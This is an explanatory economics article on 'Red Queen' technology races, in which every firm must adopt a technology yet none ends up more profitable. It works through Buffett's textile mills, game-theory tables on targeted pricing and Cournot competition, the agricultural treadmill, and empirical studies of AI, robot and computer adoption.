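# Red Queen dynamics in competitive adoption: when a technology that everyone must use produces no net advantage

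## What a Red Queen race in technology is

In a Red Queen race in technology, competing firms all adopt a new technology because each would do worse without it, but they end up no more profitable than if none had adopted it. The idea helps explain how an industry can modernise for decades without earning more. Recent papers apply it to AI in investing, hiring and automation, but one of the clearest accounts is older and concerns looms.

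In July 1985 Warren Buffett decided to close Berkshire Hathaway's textile mills, and he explained why in that year's letter to shareholders. The company had considered many proposals for machinery that would lower the cost of making cloth. Each looked like a winner on the standard tests of return on investment, and most promised more than the same money would have earned in Berkshire's very profitable candy and newspaper businesses. But competitors at home and abroad were buying similar equipment, and once enough of them had it, their lower costs led to lower prices across the industry. Buffett wrote that the investments "neutralized each other", and he compared the mills to people at a parade who each stand on tiptoe to see a little better.

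A mill that refused to invest would fall behind even its American rivals. Buffett used Burlington Industries, by far the largest American textile company, to show what happened to a company that did invest. Burlington's sales rose from $1.2 billion in 1964 to about $2.8 billion in 1985, and over that period it spent about $3 billion on capital investment, or more than $200 per share on a stock that had traded at $60. Consumer prices more than tripled over the same years, so the 1985 sales were worth less than $940 million in 1964 dollars. Burlington's returns on sales and equity also fell a long way. The stock split two for one in 1965 and sold for $34 twenty years later, equivalent to $68 before the split, which left a long-term shareholder with about a third of the stock's former purchasing power. Berkshire's own looms also lost nearly all their value. The company had paid $5,000 apiece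 for some of them in 1981, could not find a buyer at $50, and sold them for scrap at $26 each.

The case is an imperfect test. Buffett blamed low foreign wages, which were a small fraction of the American minimum wage, and excess textile capacity worldwide. Berkshire's mills had also earned poorly before most of this investment, losing $10 million on sales of $530 million in the nine years before Buffett's partnership bought control. Burlington's results after investing should ideally be compared with those in an industry where nobody had bought the new machines, rather than with its own earlier results, but no one got to observe such an industry. Buffett's letter is better evidence of how the choice looked to a manager, who expected poor returns if he invested and a slow loss of the business if he did not.

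### The name, and what changed when economists took it up

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), Alice and the Red Queen run until Alice is out of breath but end up under the tree where they started. In the Queen's country it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the image in 1973 for a hypothesis about extinction. Solé (2022) recounts in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* that Van Valen found in the fossil record that members of a group died out at a roughly constant rate, however long they had already existed. He explained this by proposing that species evolve against one another. When prey become faster, their predators must too, and neither gets any safer. Van Valen's 1973 paper described each species as, to a good approximation, "part of a zero-sum game against other species".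 Biologists still argue about the extinction pattern, though the economic idea does not depend on it. A University of Zurich team that modelled 20,000 fossils found that younger species of sharks and rays were more likely to die out, according to Nautilus' *What Does Evolutionary Age Have to Do With a Species Extinction* (2025).

Unlike species, firms make choices. Managers can foresee that rivals will copy them, try to agree on restraint, or leave the industry, which is why economists analyse the race as a game. Markets also have customers, so a race that leaves firms where they were need not be zero-sum for everyone. *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen, 1993) describes a forest in which every tree grows taller to reach the light, but all of them gather the same sunlight as before and each has a longer trunk to maintain. Nobody outside the forest wanted the extra height, whereas when mills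 race to cut the cost of cloth, buyers may pay less for it.

The economist William Baumol, who used the phrase in the title of *Red-Queen games* (2004), thought this kind of pressure did a great deal of good. In *The Free-Market Innovation Machine* (2002), he attributed the growth of free-enterprise economies in large part to market pressure that forces firms to spend continually on innovation. Parker (2016) explains Baumol's version in *Technological Change and Dynamic Equilibrium*. A firm that stopped its research would save money at first, but rivals' innovations would then push prices down while its own costs stayed high, and eventually it would have to leave the industry. Firms that keep going take in more than their operating costs, but they spend the surplus on the next round of research and are left with an ordinary return on capital. The process is a race because each round of innovation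 sets the standard that the next has to beat.

### The two-firm adoption game

The simplest model is an adoption game between two identical firms. Each firm decides once whether to adopt the technology (1) or abstain (0), without knowing what the other will do. A firm's profit is π(own choice, rival's choice), so π(1,0) is what a firm earns when it adopts and its rival does not. The example below uses invented profits, in millions of dollars a year.

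| | Rival abstains | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm abstains** | π(0,0) = 10 | π(0,1) = 4 |
| **Firm adopts** | π(1,0) = 14 | π(1,1) = 8 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no firm would gain by changing its own choice alone. It need not be an outcome that anyone likes. In the table, both firms adopting is a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that dropped the technology while its rival kept it would go from 8 to 4. It is also a Red Queen equilibrium, which requires two things:

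- π(1,1) ≥ π(0,1): when the rival has adopted, a firm does at least as well by adopting as by staying out.
- π(1,1) ≤ π(0,0): when both have adopted, neither earns more than it would have if both had abstained.

Changing one number at a time shows what each condition does. If π(1,1) were 12 instead of 8, both firms would gain from the technology, as in ordinary progress. If π(0,1) were 9, a firm would earn more by not adopting than by matching its rival, and universal adoption would not last. If π(1,1) were exactly 10, the firms would end up where they began, which is literally the Red Queen's situation.

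The table also satisfies a stricter ranking, that of the prisoner's dilemma:

π(1,0) > π(0,0) > π(1,1) > π(0,1)

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent. Here, a firm earns more by adopting whether its rival abstains (14 against 10) or adopts (8 against 4). Adoption is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. The firms' combined profit is 20 if both abstain, 18 if one adopts and 16 if both do. Joint abstention is thus the cooperative benchmark, the level of adoption the two would pick if they could choose together. But a promise to abstain would not hold by itself, since either firm could add 4 to its profit by breaking it.

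A Red Queen equilibrium can arise without a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a lone adopter earned 9 instead of 14, perhaps because the technology is expensive and customers are slow to switch. Both firms adopting would still be an equilibrium, at 8 each, but so would both abstaining, at 10 each, because neither firm would gain by adopting alone. Each would adopt only if it expected the other to. Economists call decisions strategic complements when, as here, a rival's adoption makes one's own more worthwhile, and strategic substitutes when it makes one's own less worthwhile. In the original table they are neither, because the gain from adopting is 4 either way. When each firm adopts only because it expects the other to, a believable assurance that the rival will hold back is enough to stop the race. The same assurance has no effect when adoption is dominant, because each firm then gains by adopting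 whatever its rival does.

Adoption is often a question of how much. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a theoretical paper on what traders with limited computing power can learn from markets, has each of N participants choose a rate γᵢ at which to expand its computing. The payoff is

Uᵢ = R(γᵢ − γ̄) − c(γᵢ) − δ(γ̄)S

where γ̄ is the average rate, R is the benefit of being ahead of the average, c is the cost of the effort, and the last term is the harm that everyone's expansion does to the private trading signals, S, that each participant still holds. All participants are alike, so in equilibrium all choose the same rate, and the benefit of being ahead is R(0), just as it would have been with no effort at all. What remains is the cost and the damaged signals. Someone choosing for the whole group would set the effort to zero unless it produced new knowledge of use to society.

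The paper's equilibrium condition also gives a reason to expect more waste in larger groups. It is

R′(0)(1 − 1/N) − δ′(γ*)S/N = c′(γ*)

and the left side is the private reward for a little more effort. With two participants, half of any increase by one of them goes into raising the average it is trying to beat, and it takes account of half the damage to signals. With a hundred, both shares fall to one per cent. The reward for effort goes up and so does the amount everyone spends.

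Researchers use the term "Red Queen" in different ways. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, define a Red Queen equilibrium among investment firms as one in which the marginal adopter's extra return just covers the cost of its AI and no firm can gain by switching. This definition compares adopting with abstaining once others have adopted, but not with a world in which nobody has. A claim of "no net advantage" can be true under one comparison and false under the other.

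The two-by-two table also omits the option of leaving the industry, which Buffett eventually took. Berkshire began moving cash from textiles into insurance in 1967 and closed its mills in 1985. When firms can leave and other businesses are more profitable, those that stay in a race may be the ones with the fewest alternatives, or those whose owners are slowest to look for them.

### Where the gain goes

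Profits alone cannot reveal whether a race is wasteful. The same table can describe two quite different markets.

Suppose first that the technology is a better loom. Each firm pays $3 million a year for its machines, saves $6 million in operating costs, and has to cut prices enough to save its customers $5 million. Its annual profit falls from $10 million to $8 million. The two firms gain no net advantage and together lose $4 million, but their customers gain $10 million, so society gains $6 million a year overall. In Buffett's account of the mills, lower costs also led to lower prices, but he gave no figures for cloth prices that would show how much buyers gained.

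Now suppose that the two firms divide a fixed $20 million of business, and that the technology costs each adopter $2 million a year and only helps it take business from the other. A lone adopter captures $16 million and keeps $14 million after paying for the technology, while its rival is left with $4 million. If both adopt, they split the business evenly again and keep $8 million each. Profits are the same as in the loom market, but customers gain nothing. The lone adopter's extra $6 million of business was business stealing, because its rival lost the same amount and total output did not rise. Once both have adopted, they spend a combined $4 million a year, a fifth of the prize, on the contest itself. Economists call it rent dissipation when such spending uses up much or all of the prize.

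People other than customers can also end up with the gain. If adopters all need something in limited supply, such as good land or experienced engineers, they bid up its price, and the saving turns into rent or salaries. The supplier of the technology may also gain. Parker notes that a patent holder can license an innovation to other firms for a royalty, and the two-firm game suggests how large that royalty could be. A firm whose rival has adopted earns $8 million with the technology and $4 million without it. A seller could therefore raise its annual charge by $3 million and both firms would still buy, although each would then earn $5 million instead of the original $10 million. The seller's charge is limited by the loss a customer avoids by adopting, which in a race can be far more than the technology adds to the industry's profits. The seller gains only the part of the charge above its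 own costs, since building the machines uses labour and materials.

ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators as a group capture only about 2.2 per cent of the total social surplus from their innovations. The estimate is for innovation in general, not for races specifically, but it is a reason not to infer from poor profits that a technology was worthless.

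Some economists presume that the race does good until someone shows otherwise. Baker (2007), in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, accepts that innovation can be excessive when the innovator profits mainly by taking business from rivals, and names the wasteful patent race as the leading potential example. But Baker treats this as a theoretical possibility and thinks it safe to assume that broad policies to promote innovation benefit society. That presumption is reasonable for technologies that make things cheaper or better, but much weaker for those that mostly change who wins. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models such a case in the academic job market. In the model, professors use AI to raise their research assistants' visible output, and competition uses up the benefit because everyone must produce more to keep the same standing.

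Adoption can also destroy something the adopters share. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm has sound reasons to automate, but together the firms erode the consumer demand they all depend on. This hurts the firms' owners as well as the displaced workers, and even a planner who cared only about profits would want less automation.

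## When a firm cannot afford to stay out

The two-firm table used invented profits, but a model of targeted pricing produces the same ranking using only where customers shop and what firms charge. With targeted pricing, a firm uses data about individual customers to quote each one a different price instead of posting a single price. Thisse and Vives (1988), in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, studied sellers whose customers live in different places. Economists now also apply the model to online sellers, with location representing a customer's tastes, as Rhodes and Zhou (2024) explain in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*.

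### Two firms on a line of customers

Suppose one million customers are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with firm A at 0 and firm B at 1. Each customer values the product enough to buy one unit, and buys it from whichever firm has the lower total of price and travel cost. Travelling the whole line costs t, so a customer at point x pays tx to reach A and t(1 − x) to reach B. Production costs nothing. In the figures below, t is $16 and profits are in millions of dollars.

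Take first the case where both firms post one price, a for firm A and b for firm B. The customer who finds the two equally good is at

x = 1/2 + (b − a)/2t

and A sells to everyone to the left of that point. Its profit is a times x, which is highest when a = (t + b)/2. B faces the mirror image of this rule, and the two rules agree only when both prices equal t. Each firm then sells to half the line and earns t/2. With t at $16, the price is $16 and each firm earns 8.

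If both firms target, they compete for each customer separately. Consider someone to the left of the middle. B would go as low as zero to win the sale, but the customer would still have to spend t(1 − x) on travel. A can therefore charge the difference between the two journeys and keep the customer:

t(1 − x) − tx = t(1 − 2x)

That price is $16 for a customer right next to A and falls steadily to zero at the middle of the line. It averages $8 over half a million customers, so each firm earns $4 million, or t/4.

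The remaining case has one firm on each policy. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Selling Data to a Competitor*, work it out with the timing that economists usually assume: A posts its single price a, and B sees it before making its individual offers. A customer at x could buy from A for a + tx, so B can charge up to

a + tx − t(1 − x) = a + t(2x − 1)

This is above zero for every customer to the right of x = 1/2 − a/2t, so B takes all of them. A sells to the rest and earns a(1/2 − a/2t), which is highest when a = t/2. At that price, A sells to a quarter of the line and earns t/8. B's prices rise from zero at the quarter mark to 3t/2 at B's location. B earns an average of 3t/4 on three-quarters of the customers, or 9t/16 in total. In dollars, A charges $8 and earns $2, while B charges between $0 and $24 and earns $9.

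| A's profit, B's profit | B posts one price | B targets |
|---|---|---|
| **A posts one price** | 8, 8 | 2, 9 |
| **A targets** | 9, 2 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Targeting earns a firm 9 instead of 8 if its rival posts one price, and 4 instead of 2 if its rival targets. Both firms therefore target, and each earns 4, half of what it would have earned if neither had targeted.

Customers pay $16 million in total when both firms post one price and $8 million when both target, so they gain the $8 million that the firms lose in profits. In both cases everyone buys one unit from the nearer firm, so the number of sales and the total cost of travel ($4 million) stay the same. Society as a whole loses only what the firms spend on data and software.

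The market does worse than that when only one firm targets customers. Customers between the quarter mark and the middle buy from B even though A is closer, which adds $1 million to travel costs. Customers as a group are $4 million better off than with two posted prices, but the firms are $5 million worse off, and the quarter of customers nearest B pay more than the old price of $16.

A small change in the practice can eliminate the customers' gain. In *Basing Point Pricing* (1992), Thisse and Vives put two sellers on the same line, each charging a factory price plus freight. A seller may also offer to match its rival's delivered price in the rival's territory. If rivals price aggressively, a lone matcher earns $8.64 million and the other firm $5.12 million, and if both match, each earns $6 million instead of the $8 million it would earn if neither did. Customers pay the same delivered prices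 whether both firms match or neither does. The firms spend the $4 million in lost profit on freight, because each hauls goods into the other's half of the line.

### Four conditions for the dilemma

Adoption traps firms in this way only if a firm that abstains alone earns less than it would by adopting. Against a targeting rival, a firm with one price earns 2, but it would earn 4 by targeting too. Price matching may not meet this condition. Thisse and Vives found a second possible outcome, with softer prices, when only one firm matches. In that outcome, the matcher earns about 13.4 and its rival 6.25. The rival would earn only 6 by matching too, so it does better to stay out, and adoption decisions in this case are strategic substitutes.

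The technology also has to be open to rivals on similar terms. If only B can get the customer data, B ends up earning 9 and its rival 2, and B is more profitable than before either firm targeted customers. B has little reason to hand over all its data, since the two firms' combined profit would fall from 11 to 8. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz show that B may still want to sell some of the data. If the firms share data on only part of the line, both can earn more than if B kept it all, and the arrangement that maximises their combined profit does so at customers' expense.

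For adoption to bring no net advantage, firms must also be unable to recover its cost, which includes both the technology and the price cuts that follow. Firms on this line cannot recover it because everyone already buys, so there are no new customers to win. If adoption enlarges the market or weakens competition, every firm can adopt and earn more.

Finally, firms must have no way to bind themselves to hold back. A one-sided promise doesn't help. Thisse and Vives let each firm commit to a single price policy before the competition began, and both firms still ended up targeting. In the table, a firm that commits earns 8 or 2, depending on what its rival does, while one that keeps its options open earns 9 or 4. To escape, a firm would need a promise that binds it only if its rival is bound as well.

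Some real firms do hold back. *National pricing with local quality competition* (2022) cites research finding that British electrical retailers mostly charge the same prices nationwide, while American office-supply superstores set them locally and British supermarket groups do some of each. It also cites an estimate by DellaVigna and Gentzkow that many chains could raise their profits substantially by pricing locally. Local prices are much cruder than individual ones, but under the simple model these chains should already have adopted them. They may not have done so because, as Thisse and Vives suggest, a pricing policy can act as an implicit contract with customers. A firm that breaks it damages its reputation, so customers can enforce a restraint that rivals could not.

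### One equilibrium or two

Targeting is a dominant strategy in the table, so the game has only one equilibrium. But the table assumes that targeting costs nothing to set up. Targeting raises a firm's profit by 1 if the rival posts one price and by 2 if the rival targets, so the firms' decisions are strategic complements. If the technology costs money, the number of equilibria depends on how that cost compares with these two gains.

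| Yearly cost of targeting, per firm | Best choice if the rival posts one price | Best choice if the rival targets | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1 million | Target | Target | Both target |
| Between $1 million and $2 million | Post one price | Target | Both target, or neither does |
| Above $2 million | Post one price | Post one price | Neither targets |

If targeting costs $1.5 million a year, a firm that targets alone earns $7.5 million, less than the $8 million it would earn if neither firm targeted. But if its rival targets, it earns $2.5 million by following and $2 million by staying out. Both firms may therefore stay out and earn $8 million each, or both may target and earn $2.5 million each, depending on what each expects the other to do. A lower price can also leave both firms worse off. At $2.5 million a year, neither buys the technology and each earns $8 million, while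 at $500,000 both buy it and each earns $3.5 million.

Whether a firm can get its money back also matters. If both firms have already paid the $1.5 million and cannot get a refund, giving up the technology saves nothing, so they face the original table again, in which targeting is dominant. A believable assurance from the rival would have prevented the purchase, but it would not stop either firm from targeting now. Berkshire's looms, which ended up as scrap, were this kind of purchase.

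The order in which firms set their prices can have the same effect as cost. *On the strategic choice of spatial price policy* (Aguirre Pérez and Martín Arroyuelos, 2001) reverses the usual timing, so that the targeting firm quotes first and the firm with one price replies. The dilemma then remains only if customers value the product moderately. If they value it less, there are two equilibria, one in which both firms target and one in which neither does. If they value it more, one firm targets and the other does not. When the firms set prices simultaneously, there are again two equilibria, with both firms targeting or neither.

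The usual order still describes much online selling reasonably well. A list price is public and stays up for a while, and discounts for individual customers often follow by email or through a phone app. A firm with customer data can therefore see the price it has to beat. In markets where it can't, the case that no firm can afford to stay out is weaker, and firms' beliefs about each other matter more.

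### When everyone adopts and profits rise

In the basic model every customer always buys. Suppose instead that the product is worth only $8 to each customer, while crossing the whole line still costs $16. A firm that charges everyone the same price now earns the most by charging $4. It sells to the nearest quarter of the line and earns $1 million, and the half of the customers in the middle buy nothing. With targeting, a firm can charge each person in its half of the line whatever the product is worth to them after travel costs. It sells to everyone up to the middle and earns $2 million. The rival can't win these customers, because traveling to the farther firm would cost them more than the product is worth. Both firms' profits double. Customers as a group gained $1 million from the product under single prices, and now gain nothing. Society as a whole gains $1 million, because twice as many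 people buy.

Rhodes and Zhou show how general this reversal is, using a model that allows any number of firms and many patterns of taste. If everyone would buy at a single price, targeting lowers total profit and benefits customers overall, as long as enough of them have only a mild preference between firms. Even then, customers who strongly prefer one firm's product usually pay more. If many people would not buy at a single price, targeting raises profits and leaves customers worse off.

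Targeting can raise profits even when most people would buy without it. In simulations with two firms and one common distribution of tastes, the effect depended on how many people were priced out when each firm charged everyone the same price. Targeting began to raise profits once that share reached about 11 per cent, and to hurt customers once it reached about 18 per cent. The thresholds were about 15 and 24 per cent for a second distribution, and 18 and 29 per cent for a third. Between the two thresholds in each case, both firms and customers gained. These figures come from particular mathematical distributions and do not measure any actual market, but they make it unsafe to assume that targeting is a Red Queen race where a fifth of potential buyers stay away.

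Rhodes and Zhou also find that customers can be worse off when only some firms have the data than when all or none do. In their model, though, if firms can enter the market freely, targeting leads to the socially best number of firms in the long run and benefits customers.

Pricing software can also raise profits in a market that is not growing, by reducing the incentive to undercut rivals. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. The software raised margins (price minus costs), but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

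No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from the stations' prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in an earlier article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four changes occurred within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

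Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in other ways, so a simple comparison would mix those differences with the software's effect. The team therefore relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted it, reasoning that a head office may help its stations pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average. In the small markets where all stations adopted, margins rose by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did.

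The likely reason is that petrol stations can respond quickly to each other's prices. In the model with customers along a line, each firm makes its offers once, so a firm that undercuts its rival keeps the sale. A petrol station changes its price repeatedly, and German disclosure rules make each change available to its competitors' software. After all the stations in a market had adopted, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Cutting prices first then wins very few extra drivers. Clark and Ershov compare this to the punishment that holds a cartel together, but say they know of no direct evidence that the companies involved acted unlawfully.

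The stations' decisions look like strategic complements, since a lone adopter in a small market saw no rise in its margin. But here the firms prefer the equilibrium in which everyone adopts, and drivers pay the higher margins. Margins are not quite profits, because a station still has to pay for the software, but nothing in these results suggests that adoption left the stations no better off.

The study had no data on whether competing stations used the same program, which may matter a good deal. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) proves that, in a model with two sellers, customers do worse as the sellers' algorithms become more correlated. If this also holds for stations, the same kind of software could increase competition when rivals build their own and reduce it when they all buy from one supplier.

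### What firms plan when they learn about their rivals

All these models assume that a firm pays attention to whether its rivals adopt. This is hard to confirm from adoption figures, since firms in an industry may all buy robots in the same year because robots have become cheaper. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ran an experiment instead. They added questions to the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey of companies with at least 20 employees, and about 3,000 firms answered. Each firm first guessed what share of similar companies used AI or robotics. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the firms the share for their size and sector in the previous year's survey, and asked all the firms about their plans for 2027.

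Firms underestimated adoption among their competitors by 24.6 percentage points on average, and 93 per cent of them guessed too low by at least 2.5 points. These figures come from the half that received no information about actual adoption, because many of the others could correct their first guess after seeing the answer. The information raised the share of firms planning to use robotics from 37.6 to 44.3 per cent but had no significant effect on plans to use AI.

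Cullen and colleagues estimate that when a firm expected one more percentage point of its competitors to adopt, its own chance of planning to use robots rose by about 0.7 points. This response is strong but less than one-for-one, so if every firm responded the same way, an initial one-point rise in adoption would grow to about 3.4 points and then stop, instead of spreading to every firm. The calculation is rough because the firms' expectations covered AI and robots together, while the response covered only robots.

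The answers describe intentions, and firms that plan to buy robots may find them too expensive or hard to finance. The experiment also did not measure profits. It tested whether one firm's adoption encourages another's, which happens in profitable waves of investment as well as in Red Queen races.

The study by Cullen and colleagues also cannot fully separate the fear of falling behind from learning. A manager who hears that many competitors use robots may worry about losing business to them, or may conclude that robots work better than expected. If fear were the main reason, firms that face little competition should respond least. Cullen and colleagues instead found somewhat larger responses in more concentrated markets and among firms with higher markups, though the differences were too imprecise to be statistically significant. They conclude that learning must play some part.

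The result for AI is also uncertain. The estimates were close to zero, at 2.1 points for predictive AI and −0.2 for generative AI, but the margins of error allowed for increases of up to 7.4 and 5.1 points. Firms also received a single figure for AI and robotics combined, so they could not tell how many competitors used AI alone.

A larger experiment involving some of the same researchers did find an effect. In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries in late 2025 and gave half of them figures for investment in AI alone. Firms that saw the figures planned to spend 10.13 per cent of their total investment on AI over the next year, against 8.33 per cent for the rest. These are again plans, but the measure covers how much firms intend to spend as well as whether they will use AI at all, so it could detect changes that the Italian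 questions missed.

Firms in this second experiment responded to information about domestic companies but did not respond significantly to information about foreign ones. Their response was also stronger in less concentrated domestic markets, which fits the fear of rivals better than the Italian results did. But domestic competitors are both closer rivals and a better guide to whether AI is profitable under local conditions, so firms that were only trying to learn might also have ignored the foreign information.

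## Price competition passes the gain to customers

In 1958 the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a technology race among farmers that became known as the agricultural treadmill. A single farm is too small to affect the price of its crop, so a grower who finds a cheaper way to produce wheat sells it at the same price as before and keeps the difference. This gives every grower a reason to adopt the method, and the price falls only once many of them have done so.

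### The agricultural treadmill

Suppose, with invented numbers, that wheat sells for $5 a bushel and costs $4 to grow, and that a new seed cuts the cost to $3. The first farms to plant it earn $2 a bushel instead of $1. As more farms follow, total output rises and the price drops, say to $4. Adopters then earn $1 a bushel again, while a farm that still plants the old seed earns nothing and has to switch seeds or stop growing wheat.

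The price can drop this far because people do not eat much more bread when bread gets cheaper. *Farmers as Price Takers* (Fulton, 2005) explains that farm prices fall a long way when supply outgrows demand by only a little. Fulton also stresses that farmers adopt at different times. The earliest may cut their costs by more than the price later falls, so they can gain overall. Most farmers switch after much of the benefit has gone, and the last ones typically leave farming. According to Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, part of an international assessment of agricultural research, the farmers who drop out are often too poor, too old or too ill to adopt, or have too little land. Those who remain take over their fields, and farms get larger. Farmers' unions rarely object, because their representatives tend to be early adopters.

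Land prices may absorb what is left of the gain. If the best-run farms in the example could grow wheat for $2 a bushel, they would earn $2 a bushel at the new price and could outbid their neighbours for any field for sale. Fulton argues that such low-cost farms generally set the value of land, so a higher-cost farm earns little or nothing once it counts the market price of its own land as a cost. A family that already owns its fields still gets richer when land prices rise, but it could collect that gain by renting the fields out. Anyone who buys or rents the land later pays for the advantage through a higher price or rent.

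The long-run price record fits Cochrane's account. Between 1913 and 2004, the inflation-adjusted prices that American farmers received fell by an average of 1.79 per cent a year for corn and 1.64 per cent for wheat. Soybean prices fell by an average of 1.66 per cent a year from 1924 to 2004. A price that falls by 1.79 per cent a year drops by about four-fifths in 91 years. World cereal production grew strongly from 1961 to 2004 while the harvested area hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from higher yields.

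These figures test only part of the theory, because prices would also fall if every farmer adopted at the same time and nobody was forced out of business. They also don't show what happened to farm incomes, which, as Fulton notes, depend on the markets for labour and other inputs as well. The treadmill works only when supply grows faster than demand, and world prices of meat, dairy products, fruit and vegetables showed no downward trend between 1961 and 2002, perhaps because people buy more of these foods as they get richer.

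### When farmers cannot move the price

A small exporting region can escape the treadmill, at least for a while. If the world market sets the price of wheat, a better seed lets the region's farmers sell more at the same price, and they keep the gain. Renkow (1994), in *Technology, production environment, and household income*, compares this case with a country closed to trade, where farmers have to sell a larger harvest at home, so the price falls and consumers gain. Farmers there who sell wheat but cannot use the new seed are worse off. Those who use it may gain or lose, depending on how far the price drops and how much more they can grow.

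Rice in Colombia provides a more direct test than the American price series, because some growers could adopt and others could not. Plant breeders developed high-yielding varieties for the country's irrigated land. The studies that Renkow reviews found that consumers gained, especially poor ones, as did the growers who adopted, while farmers who sold rice from unirrigated land lost income. Cochrane's theory also predicts losses for non-adopters. But the adopters as a group gained, so this was not a Red Queen equilibrium, probably in part because many of their competitors could not adopt the new varieties.

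Many poor farmers eat more grain than they grow, so a lower price helps them even if they never adopt the new varieties. Some of the gain also goes to workers. The new varieties needed more labour, and in the late 1960s the spread of high-yielding wheat drew large numbers of labourers to the Punjab from other parts of India. Real wages in most such areas rose little or not at all, although Renkow suggests they would have been lower without the new crops.

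The exporting region keeps its gain only if other regions don't make similar investments. Fulton describes an investment game in which one region's spending on better yields or cheaper transport narrows farmers' margins in other regions, which then invest in response. Like a single farm, a region too small to move the world price has good reason to invest, but when enough regions do, the price falls for all of them.

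### Two firms that choose how much to produce

The same squeeze can arise with only two firms. Suppose they make identical goods and each decides how much to produce. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Augustin Cournot, who analysed it in 1838. The price starts at $100 and falls by $1 for each unit either firm produces, and each unit costs $40 to make.

If the rival makes r units, a firm with unit cost c that makes q units earns (100 − q − r − c)q. This is highest when

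q = (100 − c − r)/2

At that output, the price exceeds the firm's unit cost by q dollars, so its profit is q². If both firms have a unit cost of $40, each makes 20 units, the price is $60, and each earns $400.

A technology then becomes available that cuts unit cost to $34 for a fixed fee of $120. If both firms buy it, each makes 22 units and earns 22², or $484, which leaves $364 after the fee. If only one buys it, that firm makes 24 units and earns $576, which leaves $456 after the fee, while its rival cuts production to 18 units and earns $324. Customers' gain, the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, equals half the square of total output.

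| | Neither adopts | One adopts | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $60 | $58 | $56 |
| Total output | 40 | 42 | 44 |
| Profit of each firm | $400 | $456 for the adopter, $324 for the other | $364 |
| Customers' gain compared with no adoption | – | $82 | $168 |
| Society's gain compared with no adoption | – | $62 | $96 |

Adoption is a dominant strategy because it raises a firm's profit from $400 to $456 if the rival abstains and from $324 to $364 if the rival adopts. Both firms therefore adopt, and each earns $36 less than if neither had. Customers gain $168, so society is $96 better off. If the firms could agree to reject the technology, they would earn $72 more in total, but their customers would lose the $168.

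The fee determines which kind of outcome occurs. Before subtracting the fee, a firm gains $176 in profit from adopting if its rival abstains and $160 if its rival adopts. The adoption decisions are therefore strategic substitutes, whereas they were complements with targeted pricing.

| Fee per firm | Who adopts | Profits compared with no adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Below $84 | Both | Both firms earn more |
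| $84 to $160 | Both | Both firms earn less |
| $160 to $176 | One | The adopter earns up to $16 more, the other $76 less |
| Above $176 | Neither | No change |

At any fee between $84 and $160, the firms are in a Red Queen equilibrium and society gains from it. But if the fee is above $154, the second firm's purchase is wasteful. Once one firm has the technology, the other gains $160 before the fee by adopting too, so it buys at any lower fee. Customers gain $86 from that second purchase, but the first firm loses $92, so the purchase adds only $154 to the total before the fee.

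Both firms' unit costs fall by $6 and the price falls by $4, so two-thirds of the saving passes to customers. With n firms and this kind of demand, the fraction passed on is n/(n + 1). Before paying the fee, the firms together keep 2/(n + 2) of the combined benefit to firms and customers, which is half for two firms, a sixth for ten and about 2 per cent for a hundred.

Having more firms also makes it more dangerous not to adopt. With eleven firms and the old technology, the price is $45 and each firm earns $25. If ten of them adopt, the price drops to $40, which equals the remaining firm's cost per unit, so that firm stops producing. If the fee is $20, all eleven adopt and each earns $10.25, less than half what it earned before. Their position is close to that of Cochrane's late adopters. The eleven firms lose about $162 in total, and their customers gain about $318.

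### Computers in large American firms

Testing this on a real industry requires measuring productivity, profits and benefits to customers separately. Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994) estimated all three for the same companies in *The Three Faces of IT Value*. They combined a survey of computer spending with the financial accounts of 367 large American firms from 1988 to 1992, for a total of 1,248 yearly observations. On average, a firm had $110 million of computers and $8.2 billion of other capital.

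To measure productivity, they estimated how a firm's output varied with its computers, its other capital and its labour, allowing for differences between years and sectors. Output was about 0.03 per cent higher for each 1 per cent increase in computer capital. Because computers were a small part of what these firms used, this implies that an extra dollar of computers added about 87 cents a year to output, compared with about 9 cents for a dollar of other capital. Computers lost value quickly, so they needed a high return to pay for themselves. Even at an annual cost of 34 cents on the dollar, the return exceeded the cost by too much to put down to chance.

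However, firms with more computers had no higher return on assets or on shareholders' equity, after controlling for size, year and sector. Their shareholders earned slightly less, but when Hitt and Brynjolfsson analyzed each year separately, the difference was statistically significant only in 1990.

The pair estimated that customers gained $4.1 billion in 1990, rising to $7.5 billion in 1992. Hitt and Brynjolfsson's follow-up study of 370 firms, *Productivity without Profit* (1996), again found higher productivity and large benefits to consumers without unusually high profits. Their explanation is close to Cochrane's. Any firm can buy a computer, so computers may be very productive without giving any one firm a lasting advantage. They cite research on banking, where cash machines and other technology created a great deal of value but also let in new competitors and pushed prices down.

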